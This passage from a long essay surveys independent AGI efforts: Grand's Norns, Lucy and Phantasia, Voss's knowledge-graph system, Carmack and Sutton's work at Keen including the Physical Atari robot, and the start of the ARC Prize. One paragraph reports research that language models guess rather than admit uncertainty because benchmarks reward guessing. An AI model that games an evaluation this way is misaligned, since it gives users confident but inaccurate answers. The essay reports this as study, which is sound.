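When a Norn eats, the food releases a hunger reducer. If the Norn is hungry, the reducer reacts with the hunger chemical and produces reward, which strengthens the connections that led to eating. If the Norn is full, the reducer has nothing to react with, so it produces no reward. Norns therefore learn to eat when they are hungry and not when they are full, although no programmer wrote that rule.

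Each connection becomes sensitive to rewards when it helps to cause an action and loses that sensitivity gradually, so a reward can still affect it after a delay, which is common. Reinforcement-learning researchers use a similar device called an eligibility trace. Each connection also has two weights. The short-term weight jumps after a single bad experience, which discourages the creature from repeating the mistake immediately, and then drifts back towards the long-term weight, which works like a running average.

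About 320 genes specify all this, including the lobes, the chemical reactions and the age at which some features switch on. When two Norns breed, the software splices their genes together, occasionally drops or duplicates one, and adds a few random mutations. Because the designers made sure that no mutation could crash the program, a spare copy of a gene can change into something new.

The designers called the brain model unambitious and its learning primitively behaviourist. They had seen Norns apparently cooperate over a ball, but couldn't tell how much of the cooperation observers were imagining. They had disconnected one mechanism for generalising, in which cells competed to represent a pattern, because it caused problems. They wrote "Sales figures will be our results" in place of experimental results.

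A Norn learns which action has worked in a situation, but not what the action will lead to, so it can't test a plan mentally before acting. Grand spent the next three decades working on brains that could predict.

### Lucy

In May 2000 Grand began work on Lucy, a robot with an orangutan's face, in a workshop at his home in Somerset. *Robot Visions*, by Castañeda and Suchman, reconstructs the project's history from Grand's web pages. His wife worked on Lucy's first monkey suit, and his son helped at the workbench.

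Grand described Lucy as a platform for research into how the brain might work. He wanted a machine brain that would organise itself into a series of more specialised machines, guided only by information from the senses, as Lacey explains in *Robots*. This is close to the idea Hawkins took from Mountcastle, and Grand was working on it five years before Numenta existed.

Grand set out his theory in a popular book, *Growing Up with Lucy*. According to Kessels's *Summary* (2008) of the book, he thought of each area of the cortex as a servo, the kind of motor that moves the rudder on a model aeroplane. A servo compares its current position with its target position and moves to close the gap. In Grand's model, each area receives input from the senses or the area below it, and a target from the area above. It sends one output down to the muscles or a lower area, and another back up.

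The theory is attractive because it accounts for several mental functions with one arrangement. Signals flowing down a chain of brain areas that deal mainly with the senses amount to anticipation, or attention, while signals flowing down a chain that deals mainly with movement amount to intention. The theory also makes prediction a basic part of the brain's work. Nerve signals take time, so to keep watching a bird in flight, you have to move your eyes to where it is about to be.

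Lucy did much less than the theory predicted. She had five processors and about 50,000 simulated neurons, and could sometimes tell an apple from a banana, as Johnson reported in *Boffin Builds World's Ugliest Robot*. She had learned to do this by trial and error, and could also follow people around a room with her eyes. Grand rated her about as intelligent as a frog, according to a profile of him in the technology magazine How We Get To Next.

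The project ran out of money twice, first in April 2002, when Grand believed he might be close to demonstrating many of the engineering principles behind the cortex. That November he won a fellowship from NESTA, a British public endowment for science and the arts, which gave him a modest income for a year and paid for better tools. He started on a second Lucy, with motors that pulled on her joints through springs to imitate muscles. The springs proved difficult, the expensive software for designing her circuit boards was full of bugs, and the fellowship soon ended. Creatures Wiki, which fans of the game maintain, lists the project as on hold from July 2005 until more funds arrived.

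Lucy provides little evidence about whether Grand's theory of the cortex was right, because he spent much of his one funded year on the mechanical engineering and electronics design he had to do before he could test it.

### The crowdfunded game

Grand's next creatures had virtual bodies. In 2011 he raised more than $50,000 on Kickstarter for *Grandroids*, a game that he promised would contain "real alien life forms". He had moved to Arizona and was working alone, with some support from two friends. By about the end of 2015, according to How We Get To Next, his creatures could walk by coordinating dozens of simulated muscles, remember where they had last seen their prey, and plan a route to it. He hoped to release the game in 2016.

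Cliqist (2016) reported that Grand's 2016 update on the public Kickstarter page was his first there since April 2014, though he had been writing to his backers on a private site. He later renamed the project *Phantasia*, and in 2025 he released a new version to backers and to members paying $5 a month. In the post announcing it, Phantasia's *We're back in business!*, Grand wrote of the creatures, "You wouldn't believe how complex their biology is, given how stupid they still are." They walked into walls, became fixated on things and had trouble even learning to eat, which Norns had managed in 1996.

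Later that year he published a bigger update and then withdrew it, explaining in Phantasia's *Build 0.1.0* that it wasn't ready. He then began moving the creatures into a shared online village. Phantasia's *Quickie updatey thingy* lists what he had finished, including the ability to recognise up to 64 individuals by sight and a basic form of death. Until then the creatures had been unable to die. In early 2026 he wrote from hospital, in Phantasia's *Er, unexpected snag!*, that he was about to have heart surgery. There was no new build, he had worked for years with no income, and he still meant to finish. That post was the newest listed on Phantasia in early April 2026.

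The creatures' brains still use the servo idea. Grand explained the current version to a few players in a forum thread, *Copypasta from an ongoing conversation about my brain model*. The brain consists of many maps, each a flat sheet of simulated cortical columns. A peak of activity in one layer of a map marks the apparent state of some part of the world, and a peak in another layer marks the state the creature wants. The map acts to bring the first into line with the second, and the desired state in one map determines the desired states in others.

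He takes two large shortcuts so that this will run on a home computer. Maps pass each other only the position, height and sharpness of a peak, instead of the whole pattern. And a creature identifies each object from five numbers the object supplies, instead of from an image. The second shortcut removes much of the problem of vision, which he had at least attempted with Lucy.

Grand calls the model "just a hunch" and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has built a system like it. Its principle resembles other theories. William Powers argued in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that the brain is a hierarchy of control systems in which each level sets targets for the one below, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed a mathematical theory in which animals act to make their predictions come true. Researchers can test and criticise those theories because they are in print.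 Grand says he has a lot to say about his own theory but no time to say it while he is trying to earn his rent.

Grand defended his slow progress to How We Get To Next by comparing most AI researchers to people trying to reach the moon by jumping. When someone jumps a foot higher than everyone else, people call it progress, but nobody will ever reach the moon that way. He expects the interesting behaviour in his own project to appear at the end, once all the parts work together. If it does all come at the end, nobody, including Grand, can tell beforehand whether the project is close to working or will never work.

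Grand also compared human thought to the tip of an iceberg, which can't stay afloat without the animal abilities underneath, such as walking and finding your way home. As a claim about what machines can do, this looks wrong, because language models have since done a great deal of mathematics without having learned to walk. He might reply that they still lack what he means by intelligence. His own test is whether a machine can learn to tie its shoelaces without having been designed to do so. *Phantasia*'s creatures struggle to eat a mushroom and are far from passing this test.

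### Peter Voss and the name "AGI"

Peter Voss started in electronics, moved into software, and wrote a package for running a company's accounts, stock and orders. Voss says the firm that sold it grew to 400 people and went public within seven years. It bothered him that software failed on anything its programmers hadn't foreseen. He spent several years studying philosophy, psychology and computer science to find out what intelligence was, and in 2001 he founded Adaptive AI to build it.

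At about that time the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was planning a book by people who still wanted to build thinking machines. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested calling their goal "artificial general intelligence". Voss was part of the same small circle and wrote a chapter for the book, which appeared in 2007. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase ten years earlier, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, but Goertzel, Legg, Voss and their colleagues got other people to use it, and the whole field adopted it.

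His chapter, *Essentials of General Intelligence*, argues that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills rather than a large stock of them. He wanted a system that would learn as it went along, from few examples, and use what it learned straight away.

### A graph that learns

Voss calls his approach cognitive AI. He and the computer scientist Mladjan Jovanovic described the current design in *Concepts Is All You Need* (2023). The design centres on a knowledge graph, a network in which each point stands for a thing or an idea and each link for a relation between two of them. The same graph holds facts, concepts, skills and the history of a conversation. Concepts have graded features, so the software can match new input to something similar when there is no exact match.

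Suppose you tell the system that your sister Anna has given up meat. It has to identify her as the Anna you mentioned last week, find her in the graph and add a link. It can then use the new fact in the next sentence, without retraining. You can also inspect the graph to see why the system gave a particular answer, which is much harder with a neural network.

The difficulty is that the example relies on unstated knowledge. If you then ask what to cook for Anna, the system needs the information that bacon is meat, that soup may contain stock made from bones, and that you probably want a meal she would enjoy, not just one she can eat. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, employed people to enter such common-sense knowledge by hand. After decades and millions of entries, Cyc still didn't have the common sense of a child.

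Voss answers that his system should acquire such knowledge itself, through reading and conversation, once its basic abilities are good enough. That would make it very different from Cyc. But learning this way is also the hardest part of the programme, and the results in the 2023 paper are preliminary.

Parts of the technology did become products. In the late 2000s Voss launched SmartAction, which automated customer-service phone calls for businesses. He later left to return to development, and his next company, Aigo, sold what he called a chatbot with a brain to customers including the gift retailer 1-800-Flowers. These sales show that the software was useful, since a business that handles real callers is harder to satisfy than a friendly audience at a demonstration. They are weak evidence of general intelligence, because a business buys a phone system to do a narrow job.

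Aigo has no published score on any standard public benchmark. The closest thing is the company's own test, reported in *Concepts Is All You Need*. Voss's team gave Aigo and two language models of the time a series of simple statements, then asked questions about them, and Aigo did far better. But the team chose a task that suited its own system. Language models can also process far more text at once now than they could in 2023, so it would be much harder for Aigo to beat them on the same test today.

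### Voss's case against statistical models

Voss and Jovanovic argued in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) that purely statistical systems, including LLMs, are unlikely to lead to general intelligence. In his popular writing, Voss explains this using the letters of "GPT". The G is for generative, and a system that generates plausible text will make things up. The P is for pretrained, and a system that finishes its training before anyone uses it can't learn from what happens afterwards. The T is for transformer, a type of network that needs bulk training on enormous amounts of data, whereas a child can learn a new word from one or two examples. He adds that such systems don't form concepts or reason about them as people do.

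The complaint about reasoning is now the weakest. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models wrote full proofs in ordinary language. In 2026, Astra achieved a near-perfect score on FrontierMath. Even if the models don't reason the way people do, it is difficult to name a kind of mathematical problem that this stops them from solving.

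The argument about data has always covered two separate issues, training a model and teaching it something new afterward. Training a language model takes far more text than any person could read, but a trained model can learn something new from very little. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Astra's best score on ARC Prize's latest test, which consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, also suggests that a trained model can learn from little data.

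Voss's criticism that language models make things up is better supported, though the fault may not be permanent. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that some errors follow from the statistics of training, but that the problem persists partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. If they are right, changing how benchmarks are scored would remove some of the errors without requiring a different kind of system.

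His best point is about pretraining. Gemini lost its ability to use Kalamang as soon as the grammar book was no longer in its context window. Researchers have tried to let models update their own weights, with mixed success. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material from a new text and then learn from it. The model learned new facts, but it got worse at recalling earlier ones as the updates accumulated, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

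Voss was asking for systems that learn continually long before anyone had built an LLM, so he didn't invent the requirement to keep language models out. By his definition, a system that can't keep learning isn't general, however good it is at mathematics.

But Voss's conclusion also assumes that nothing around the frozen network can make up for what it lacks. Brockman thinks that written notes can. Experiments would have to settle whether notes are enough for a skill that takes months to acquire, such as doing a particular job well, because Voss's argument doesn't. If he turned out to be right about notes, that would be a reason to look for an alternative to LLMs, but he would still have to show that his knowledge graph is a good one.

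### What each could show after ten years

Grand began Lucy in 2000 and Voss founded his company a year later. Lucy, a robot, had once told apples from bananas, and Grand had written a book explaining how he thought its brain should work. In 2010, outsiders could examine his ideas in detail but could see very little intelligence in the robot. In 2011, people who phoned a business that used SmartAction could have a useful conversation with a machine, but they couldn't tell from the call how much it had learned for itself and how much Voss's staff had prepared for calls of that kind. Neither the robot nor the calls showed a system mastering a job that its maker hadn't prepared it for, which is roughly what both men meant by general intelligence.

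## John Carmack and Keen Technologies: learning in real time from video games

Carmack came to AI because deep learning had started to work, unlike Grand and Voss, who designed their systems before it had achieved much. He had read some early AI books as a teenager but paid the field little attention for decades while he worked on games, rockets and headsets. Around 2018 he decided to find out how much of the excitement was hype. He spent a week away with a computer and a stack of reference material, rebuilding the basic methods himself until he felt able to hold a serious conversation with a researcher.

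In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from early 2023, Carmack said that Sam Altman of OpenAI then invited him to a conference, where Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, tried to hire him. Carmack was flattered, since he was known as a systems engineer and had only a basic knowledge of AI. He asked Sutskever for a reading list and read all of the roughly 40 research papers on it, which Sutskever had told him would cover 90% of what mattered if he really learned them.

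If Sutskever was even roughly right, a good programmer could catch up with the field in months. That is encouraging for outsiders, but it also means knowing those papers gave Carmack no advantage over the thousands of others who had read them.

For almost three years after his 2019 announcement, Carmack paid for the work himself. In August 2022 his new company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in a round led by Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and the entrepreneur Daniel Gross. The other investors included Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and the venture capital firm Sequoia. Carmack could have provided the money himself, but he said in Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) that he had found he "was still not committing", and that having other people's money at risk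 would make him more disciplined. That December he gave up his remaining work at Meta, formerly Facebook.

Carmack planned to make the $20 million last, because he thought the task would take a decade. He didn't want to spend $100 million on a warehouse of GPUs before he had worked out what to run on them. Over ten years, $20 million comes to about $167,000 a month, not much more than the Gates Foundation was paying for Hawkins's project.

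### A couple of percent

In 2019 Carmack called his chance of contributing "non-negligible". By 2023 he put the odds of somebody showing clear "signs of life" of AGI by 2030 at 60%, up from 50% a few years earlier, and the odds by 2050 at 95%. By signs of life he meant a being, running on computers, that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious. It could be like a toddler, unable to multiply but able to learn what you taught it. He put his own chance of success at "a couple percent", which he called "not a bad bet" because he thought success would be worth trillions of dollars.

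The arithmetic is easy to check. Take 2% as the chance and $1 trillion as the prize:

0.02 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $20 billion

The expected return of $20 billion is a thousand times the $20 million Carmack raised. On these numbers, he would break even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. But whoever invents AGI won't keep all the value it creates. If Keen kept 1% of the $1 trillion, the expected return would fall to $200 million, which is still ten times the money raised.

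But the main cost was the opportunity Carmack gave up. Brendan Iribe, a former colleague at Oculus, wanted him to join a company that would use AI to make content for games, and Carmack thought it was almost certain to be worth a billion dollars. If its chance of getting there was 80%, he gave up an expected $800 million. With a 2% chance of success, AGI would have to be worth at least $40 billion to Keen to match that, or 4% of the trillion, so the bet looks good. With a 0.1% chance, it would have to be worth $800 billion, so the bet looks poor unless Keen could keep most of AGI's value.

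If Carmack's two estimates referred to the same period, he was claiming about a thirtieth of the world's total chance of success for a company that had five people in 2023. If chances were proportional to headcount, the worldwide field would have had only 150 people, but it had many thousands. He must therefore have thought that his ability or his choice of direction mattered far more than headcount. He did say that he knew of nobody working on the problem who was significantly smarter than he was.

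Carmack also admitted that he would probably fail. He told his investors only that he might figure out some of the important things, and he could imagine finding "two super-clever things" and then joining someone else. He added that this was a bad way for most people to think. Someone who stakes their savings on a 2% chance will almost certainly lose them, while Carmack was already rich and risked mainly his time.

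### The case for an independent bet

Carmack chose his direction in response to what he saw as "groupthink" in AI. OpenAI, then Google, then Facebook had released image generators, all within months. He thought the big companies could copy one another so quickly because they hired from the same pool of academic researchers, who had similar backgrounds and were "all kind of swimming in the same direction". In the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's announcement *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), he said that AI was "still dominated by fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs."

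Carmack compared himself to a random starting point in machine learning, offering to be one of several in the search for AGI. Training improves a network step by step from wherever it begins, and it can get stuck at a solution that is better than everything nearby but far from the best. One remedy is to train several networks from different starting points.

This is sound as an argument about what the world should want. Suppose the mainstream approach has a 60% chance of leading to AGI and plenty of competent laboratories are already pursuing it. Another laboratory like them adds almost nothing, because they all fail if the approach is wrong. An unrelated attempt with a 2% chance raises the total to 60.8%, since it helps only in the 40% of cases where the others fail. That increase would be worth much more than the few million dollars a year it would cost.

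This doesn't mean Carmack's own chance was any higher. Random starts work because engineers run many of them and keep the best, and most of the rest are worse than the standard solution. Keen's direction was also less independent than Hawkins's or Voss's. Carmack expected the tools of deep learning to be enough to reach AGI with perhaps half a dozen more insights, and he believed the program would be short enough for one person to write. He wanted to combine those tools with reinforcement learning and video games, the combination with which DeepMind had made its name in 2013.

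### Sutton joins

Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, joined Keen in September 2023. He had developed some of the basic methods of reinforcement learning and co-written the field's standard textbook, which Carmack had read twice. Sutton had led Google's research in Edmonton until the company closed its DeepMind office there, and he later shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Snyder (2023) reported in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* that Sutton and Carmack were loosely aiming for a prototype with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child by about 2030. Carmack admitted that they couldn't yet list the problems they would have to solve.

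By 2025 the company had six researchers: Carmack, Sutton, Joseph Modayil, Khurram Javed, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler. Carmack said they were split between academic and industry backgrounds. Although an outsider had founded Keen and set its direction, it was no longer a team of outsiders, so whatever it achieves will be only partly evidence of what an outsider can do.

### Early missteps

Carmack described Keen's work in a 2025 talk at an AI conference in Edmonton, beginning with what he had got wrong. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) introduces the recording. His notes, Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), and his slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, are also public.

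He had started at too low a level, writing his own code for individual GPU operations. He then moved by stages to ready-made libraries and finally to PyTorch, the high-level toolkit most researchers use. He had also spent too long on small experiments on his own machines before renting bigger ones. In the 1990s, his games were possible because he could get more out of the hardware than anyone else. In research, the number of ideas you can try in a week matters more, and most of them will fail however fast the code runs.

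He also chose the wrong games. He began with the Sega Master System, a console from the 1980s, partly because its games were more sophisticated than Atari's and partly "to just be a little contrarian". But he couldn't tell whether his Sega results were good, so he switched to Atari, for which researchers had published results for a decade. Anyone who works on a problem that nobody else has chosen has the same difficulty.

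Carmack's most ambitious early idea was to begin with video. He imagined an endless wall of television and games, across which a program would move its attention according to its own curiosity. He thought that if the program first learned from television that objects still exist when out of sight, games should be easier for it to understand. He eventually decided to leave video for later because learning to play several games was already hard enough.

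### Games that don't wait

DeepMind's 2013 program learned seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen, a 2015 version learned dozens, and by 2025 later programs had matched or beaten the best reported human scores on most of them. But the usual allowance of practice is 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, while a person can learn one of these games in an hour or so. More recent methods need far less. One of them, BBF (short for "bigger, better, faster"), learns many of the games from about two hours of play.

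Carmack accepted those results but objected to the conditions under which they were obtained. In a standard simulation, the game stops after every frame, waits for the program to choose an action, however long that takes, and applies it immediately. "Reality is not a turn based game," he wrote. In his setup, the game keeps running and the program has to keep up.

That causes two problems. A program can act only as often as it can compute a decision, and some of the methods that need the least practice are far too slow to play live. Even an instant decision takes effect late, because cameras, screens and joysticks all add delay. People react late too, taking more than 160 milliseconds on average. When Carmack added a delay to existing programs, the older and simpler methods got only gradually worse. Many of the best modern ones did drastically worse, because they learn to predict what each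 action will do and assume that it takes effect at once.

Giving the program the exact length of the delay can repair much of the damage. Carmack regards this as avoiding the problem, since a real robot's delays vary and it isn't given their length. Another common shortcut is to train on many copies of a game at once, which makes learning easier because the copies provide varied experience. Carmack rejected this too, because an animal has only one life to learn from.

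### One game after another

The harder problem is learning a second game without losing the first. Existing programs can learn many games if they practise them all in the same period. Carmack reported that if a program learns one game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first, it starts out playing almost at random. It relearns the game faster than it did the first time, so it retains something, but a person who hasn't played for years retains much more.

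This catastrophic forgetting happens because the games share the same weights. Every time the program adjusts them to play Ms. Pac-Man slightly better, it also slightly changes how it would play Pong. These side effects don't cancel out, because a long series of random steps drifts away from its starting point. Over billions of updates, the drift destroys the old skill.

Language models mostly avoid this forgetting during their main training because engineers shuffle the text and train on enormous batches. Carmack pointed out that you couldn't train one by having it read through a library in order, because it would forget each book while reading the next. A program that learns from its own experience as it happens can't mix in data it hasn't seen yet, but it can store old frames and mix them with new ones, a method researchers call experience replay.

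Storing everything Keen's later system sees would be practical. The system shrinks each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, about 49,000 bytes. At 30 images a second, an uncompressed record would take 127 gigabytes a day, or some 46 terabytes a year, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. But a program that practises on old recordings may greatly overestimate a move it never tried, and it can't discover the error without playing the game again. In Carmack's phrase, it drifts into "a coherent fantasy untested by reality".

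Carmack wanted programs to remember what they had learned and also use it to learn new games faster. Someone who has mastered dozens of games picks up the next one quickly, but he complained that even the best programs begin each new game playing "like an idiot". OpenAI once ran a contest to encourage this kind of transfer, using levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, but the winners learned from scratch in the time allowed. For Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many games and other tasks, earlier learning made a new game harder to learn.

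Networks can also lose plasticity, which means they get worse at learning anything new after they have been learning for a long time. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues measured this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. The network got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a much simpler model would do. BBF performs well partly because it resets parts of its network from time to time, which Carmack took as a clear sign that something fundamental was wrong with the standard methods.

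Any one of these faults is easy to fix at the expense of another. Freezing the program's weights prevents it from forgetting, but also from learning. Repeatedly resetting them keeps it able to learn but erases its skills. Carmack therefore proposed a benchmark to test for all the faults together. A program would play eight games in sequence, for 400,000 frames each, and repeat the sequence twice. Only the last of the three rounds would count. To do well, the program would need to learn fast, remember what it had learned in the first two rounds and, ideally, use what it learned in one game to help with another.

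The rules would prevent the usual shortcuts. Nobody would tell the program which game it was playing. The games would sometimes repeat its previous action instead of the one it had just chosen, so it couldn't rely on memorising a fixed series of moves. It would also have to beat BBF, which would learn each game from scratch. The whole test would take 9.6 million frames, less than two days of play, so a small laboratory could run it. The slides have question marks after the numbers of games, rounds and frames, which were still tentative.

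### The robot

Keen's main publication so far, *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), deals with delay and the physical world. It describes a robot that plays Atari games by looking at a screen and moving a joystick. Sutton and Carmack are among the paper's five authors. Carmack had shown an earlier version of the robot at his 2025 talk and called it "kind of a stunt", though he also meant it as a reality check for anyone who thought intelligent robots were close.

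A camera films a small screen, and a desktop computer chooses one of 18 actions. Three motors then push an ordinary Atari joystick and its fire button. The motors sit in a frame that a consumer 3D printer can make in about 12 hours. The joystick plugs into a second device, built around a Raspberry Pi computer, which runs the game at 60 frames a second. The team put the cost at under $1,000 and published the building instructions and the code.

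Making the robot last took a good deal of engineering. Screws worked loose and the plastic gears in the motors wore out, so the team switched to thread-locking glue and metal gears. Then the joystick started to wear out, which surprised them, since people use these joysticks for years. The robot was moving it too violently. The team made the movements smoother, but then a stuck motor could draw so much current that someone had to restart it by hand. They fixed that with a "reflex", code that constantly checks the motor's current and lets the motor go limp for a thousandth of a second whenever it draws too much. After that, the robots ran for weeks without a mechanical failure.

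The program's reward comes from changes in the score, but reading the score proved surprisingly difficult. At the time of the 2025 talk, Keen was still using several score readers and worried that they would malfunction in public. In the final version, the screen shows coded black-and-white markers beside the game that report each reward as plus or minus one. Four more markers show the program the corners of the picture. This is a sensible way to build an instrument, but it means the robot doesn't have to find the game on the screen or work out what counts as doing well.

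The researchers measured the delay by displaying a marker that called for a particular action and timing how long the joystick took to produce the matching electrical signal. The delay was roughly 165 milliseconds, which is similar to a person's reaction time and lasts about ten frames of the game. This excludes the time the neural network needs to choose an action, so the full delay in play is longer.

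The learning method is mostly standard. The network estimates how much reward will follow from an action, given what the camera sees and what the program has recently done, and after each move it adjusts the estimate towards a target:

target = *r*₁ + 0.99*r*₂ + 0.99²*r*₃ + … + 0.99¹¹*r*₁₂ + 0.99¹²*V*

Here *r*₁ to *r*₁₂ are the rewards over the next 12 frames, and *V* is the network's estimate of the rewards after that. A reward counts 1% less for each frame of delay. At 30 camera frames a second, a reward one second away counts for about 74% of its value, and one ten seconds away for about 5%. This time horizon is long enough for returning a ball but too short for planning a route through a building.

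The first experiment covered six games: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. The team ran each game four or five times with the same settings, starting each run with an untrained network. Each run lasted about five and a half hours, for a total of around 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. The program improved at all six games, and its results were similar across runs of the same game.

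Javed and colleagues report the average reward per time step, which they consider a better measure for a learner that never stops, while most Atari research reports final scores. This makes it hard to compare the robot's play with a person's, or with that of programs that play in simulation. In the 2025 slides, Carmack had written only that human-level performance "looks feasible".

In the second experiment, the team trained programs for six hours, then tested them on the robot they had learned on and on another of the same design with its own joystick. The programs did worse on the unfamiliar robot in all six games, especially where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle still moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two games, the team let the program keep learning after the switch, and it improved.

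Two robots made from the same parts list differed enough that a skill learned on one worked less well on the other, so a robot that stops learning when it leaves the factory may perform worse as soon as a motor wears. This supports Carmack and Sutton's view that learning should continue during use. But each program had practised on only one robot, so its training didn't require it to cope with variation. Robotics researchers often deal with this by training in many slightly different simulations, as OpenAI did in 2019 with a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. Keen hasn't compared that method with continued learning, though Javed and colleagues suggest such comparisons as a use for their platform.

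It's too early to tell whether other laboratories will build the robot and run their own experiments on it. If they do, Keen will have contributed a component that the field adopts. The work is modest progress towards toddler-level AI. The program learned one game at a time and started from nothing in each, so the experiments didn't test whether it could remember an old game or use it to learn a new one, which were the problems Carmack had called fundamental a year earlier. The learning method also doesn't look like one of his half-dozen missing insights, since most of its parts were familiar before Keen existed.

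### Sutton and Javed leave

In July 2026, the month after the paper appeared, Sutton and Javed left to found Oak Lab, a company in Toronto. Javed was the paper's first author and had designed the robot. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Sutton praised Carmack and said that he and Javed wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence".

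In his announcement, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Sutton wrote that Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in reinforcement learning and in learning from experience during use. But he considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as saying they need "a thorough reworking". Oak Lab's methods learn from each moment as it happens, without storing or replaying anything.

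Carmack had publicly doubted this idea a year before, writing in his 2025 notes that Sutton and Modayil liked learning without a store of past experience, but that he was "skeptical that they will be able to learn diverse tasks over days of training." The robot's program did use such a store. It learned from 16 moments at a time, the four most recent and 12 chosen at random from the past. Still, Sutton put his name to that paper, and he and Carmack worked together for almost three years, with their disagreement public for at least part of that time. There is no good reason to assume that the disagreement caused the split.

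Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", as he said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Part of his cure is to give every weight in the network its own learning speed. In the simplest case, after each new example,

change in weight *i* = *α*ᵢ × error × input *i*

In the most basic form of training, all the weights share the same *α*. In IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, each weight has its own *α*ᵢ. The method increases *α*ᵢ when the weight's recent changes have mostly been in the same direction, which suggests a real pattern, and reduces it when they have cancelled out, which suggests noise. Weights that have settled should then change little when new data arrives. The Next Web reported that in Oak Lab's first tests, a version of IDBD for neural networks found the real pattern in noisy data where the standard method failed.

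The other part is continual backprop, which Sutton and his Alberta colleagues developed to counter loss of plasticity. A normal network gets random weights only once, at the start, and gradually loses the variety they provide. Continual backprop keeps adding a few units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which are useful.

Both ideas are plausible, but a method that can pick out a pattern from noise may still forget Pong after a week of Ms. Pac-Man. If both games depend on the same weight, a week of Ms. Pac-Man could push that weight steadily in one direction, and under the rule above, a steady push makes the weight change faster. Replay avoids this by keeping some Pong in the training data. Sutton and Javed may have an answer, and Carmack's proposed benchmark would be a good way to test it.

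Oak Lab's long-term goal is a program with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this was impossible with current technology, because just keeping the weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton supported this estimate by calculating that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so a program that needs 2,000 watts today would then need only 20. At the same rate, efficiency improves only tenfold in five years.

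Javed plans to start with a handful of people and grow slowly to perhaps two or three times that number. He argues that the large laboratories can't pursue a new method because it will perform worse than the old one at first and they have products to protect. Carmack makes a similar case for independence, but Oak Lab's founders are career researchers, so its results will be evidence about small teams but not about outsiders.

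Keen has lost its most famous scientist and the designer of its robot, and it doesn't appear to have announced a new research plan since they left. Carmack's date for toddler-level AI is less than four years away.

### The decision to avoid language models

Carmack says he chose not to work on LLMs, which were already becoming the centre of the field when he raised his money. He finds their achievements "awe inspiring" but thinks few people outside the field appreciate that a model can "know everything without learning anything". Its knowledge comes from an enormous blend of text, whereas people and animals learn from a stream of events that they can influence. He also thought plenty of people were already working on LLMs.

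Sutton is more dismissive. He told Sequoia Capital that language models were an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, but he put language at only a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. He also said that nothing whose weights never change could really have expertise. Carmack was less sure, and in the 2025 notes he admitted he was "at least a little wary" that large pretrained models might absorb traditional reinforcement learning. He asked whether you could tell an LLM to learn carefully how to do well in an environment nothing like its training data. If that worked, he wrote, it would be "an important Bitter Lesson", even if it was grotesquely inefficient.

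He was alluding to Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that make better use of more computing power repeatedly outperform AI systems into which researchers build their own understanding. Sutton usually criticizes systems that contain a lot of built-in human knowledge, but Carmack worried that the lesson might one day apply to reinforcement learning specialists like Sutton and himself.

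Language models have at least begun to learn unfamiliar games, given how well GPT-6 Astra did on ARC Prize's games. The AGI Society notes that a system has to infer the goal of these games for itself. But the games wait for the player to move, so the result doesn't settle whether a language model could learn Ms. Pac-Man through a camera and a joystick while the ghosts keep moving.

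## Mike Knoop and François Chollet: the ARC Prize and Ndea

Before Carmack outlined a benchmark for the abilities he thought AI lacked, Mike Knoop and François Chollet had already built one, offered a million dollars in prizes and invited anyone to try it.

Knoop ran the AI work at Zapier before he turned to general intelligence. Chollet, who spent about nine years at Google, developed both the theory and the test, so the main ideas behind this attempt came from someone who was at least partly an insider.

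Knoop and Chollet launched the ARC Prize contest in June 2024 because they thought progress towards AGI had stalled and that the missing ideas might come from outside the large laboratories. Individuals, small teams and frontier laboratories all took versions of the same test, and the organisers published the results, whereas Numenta and Voss had mostly evaluated their own work.

### Intelligence as efficiency

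In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because you can buy it. A programmer can write knowledge of chess into a program, or let the program play millions of games. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

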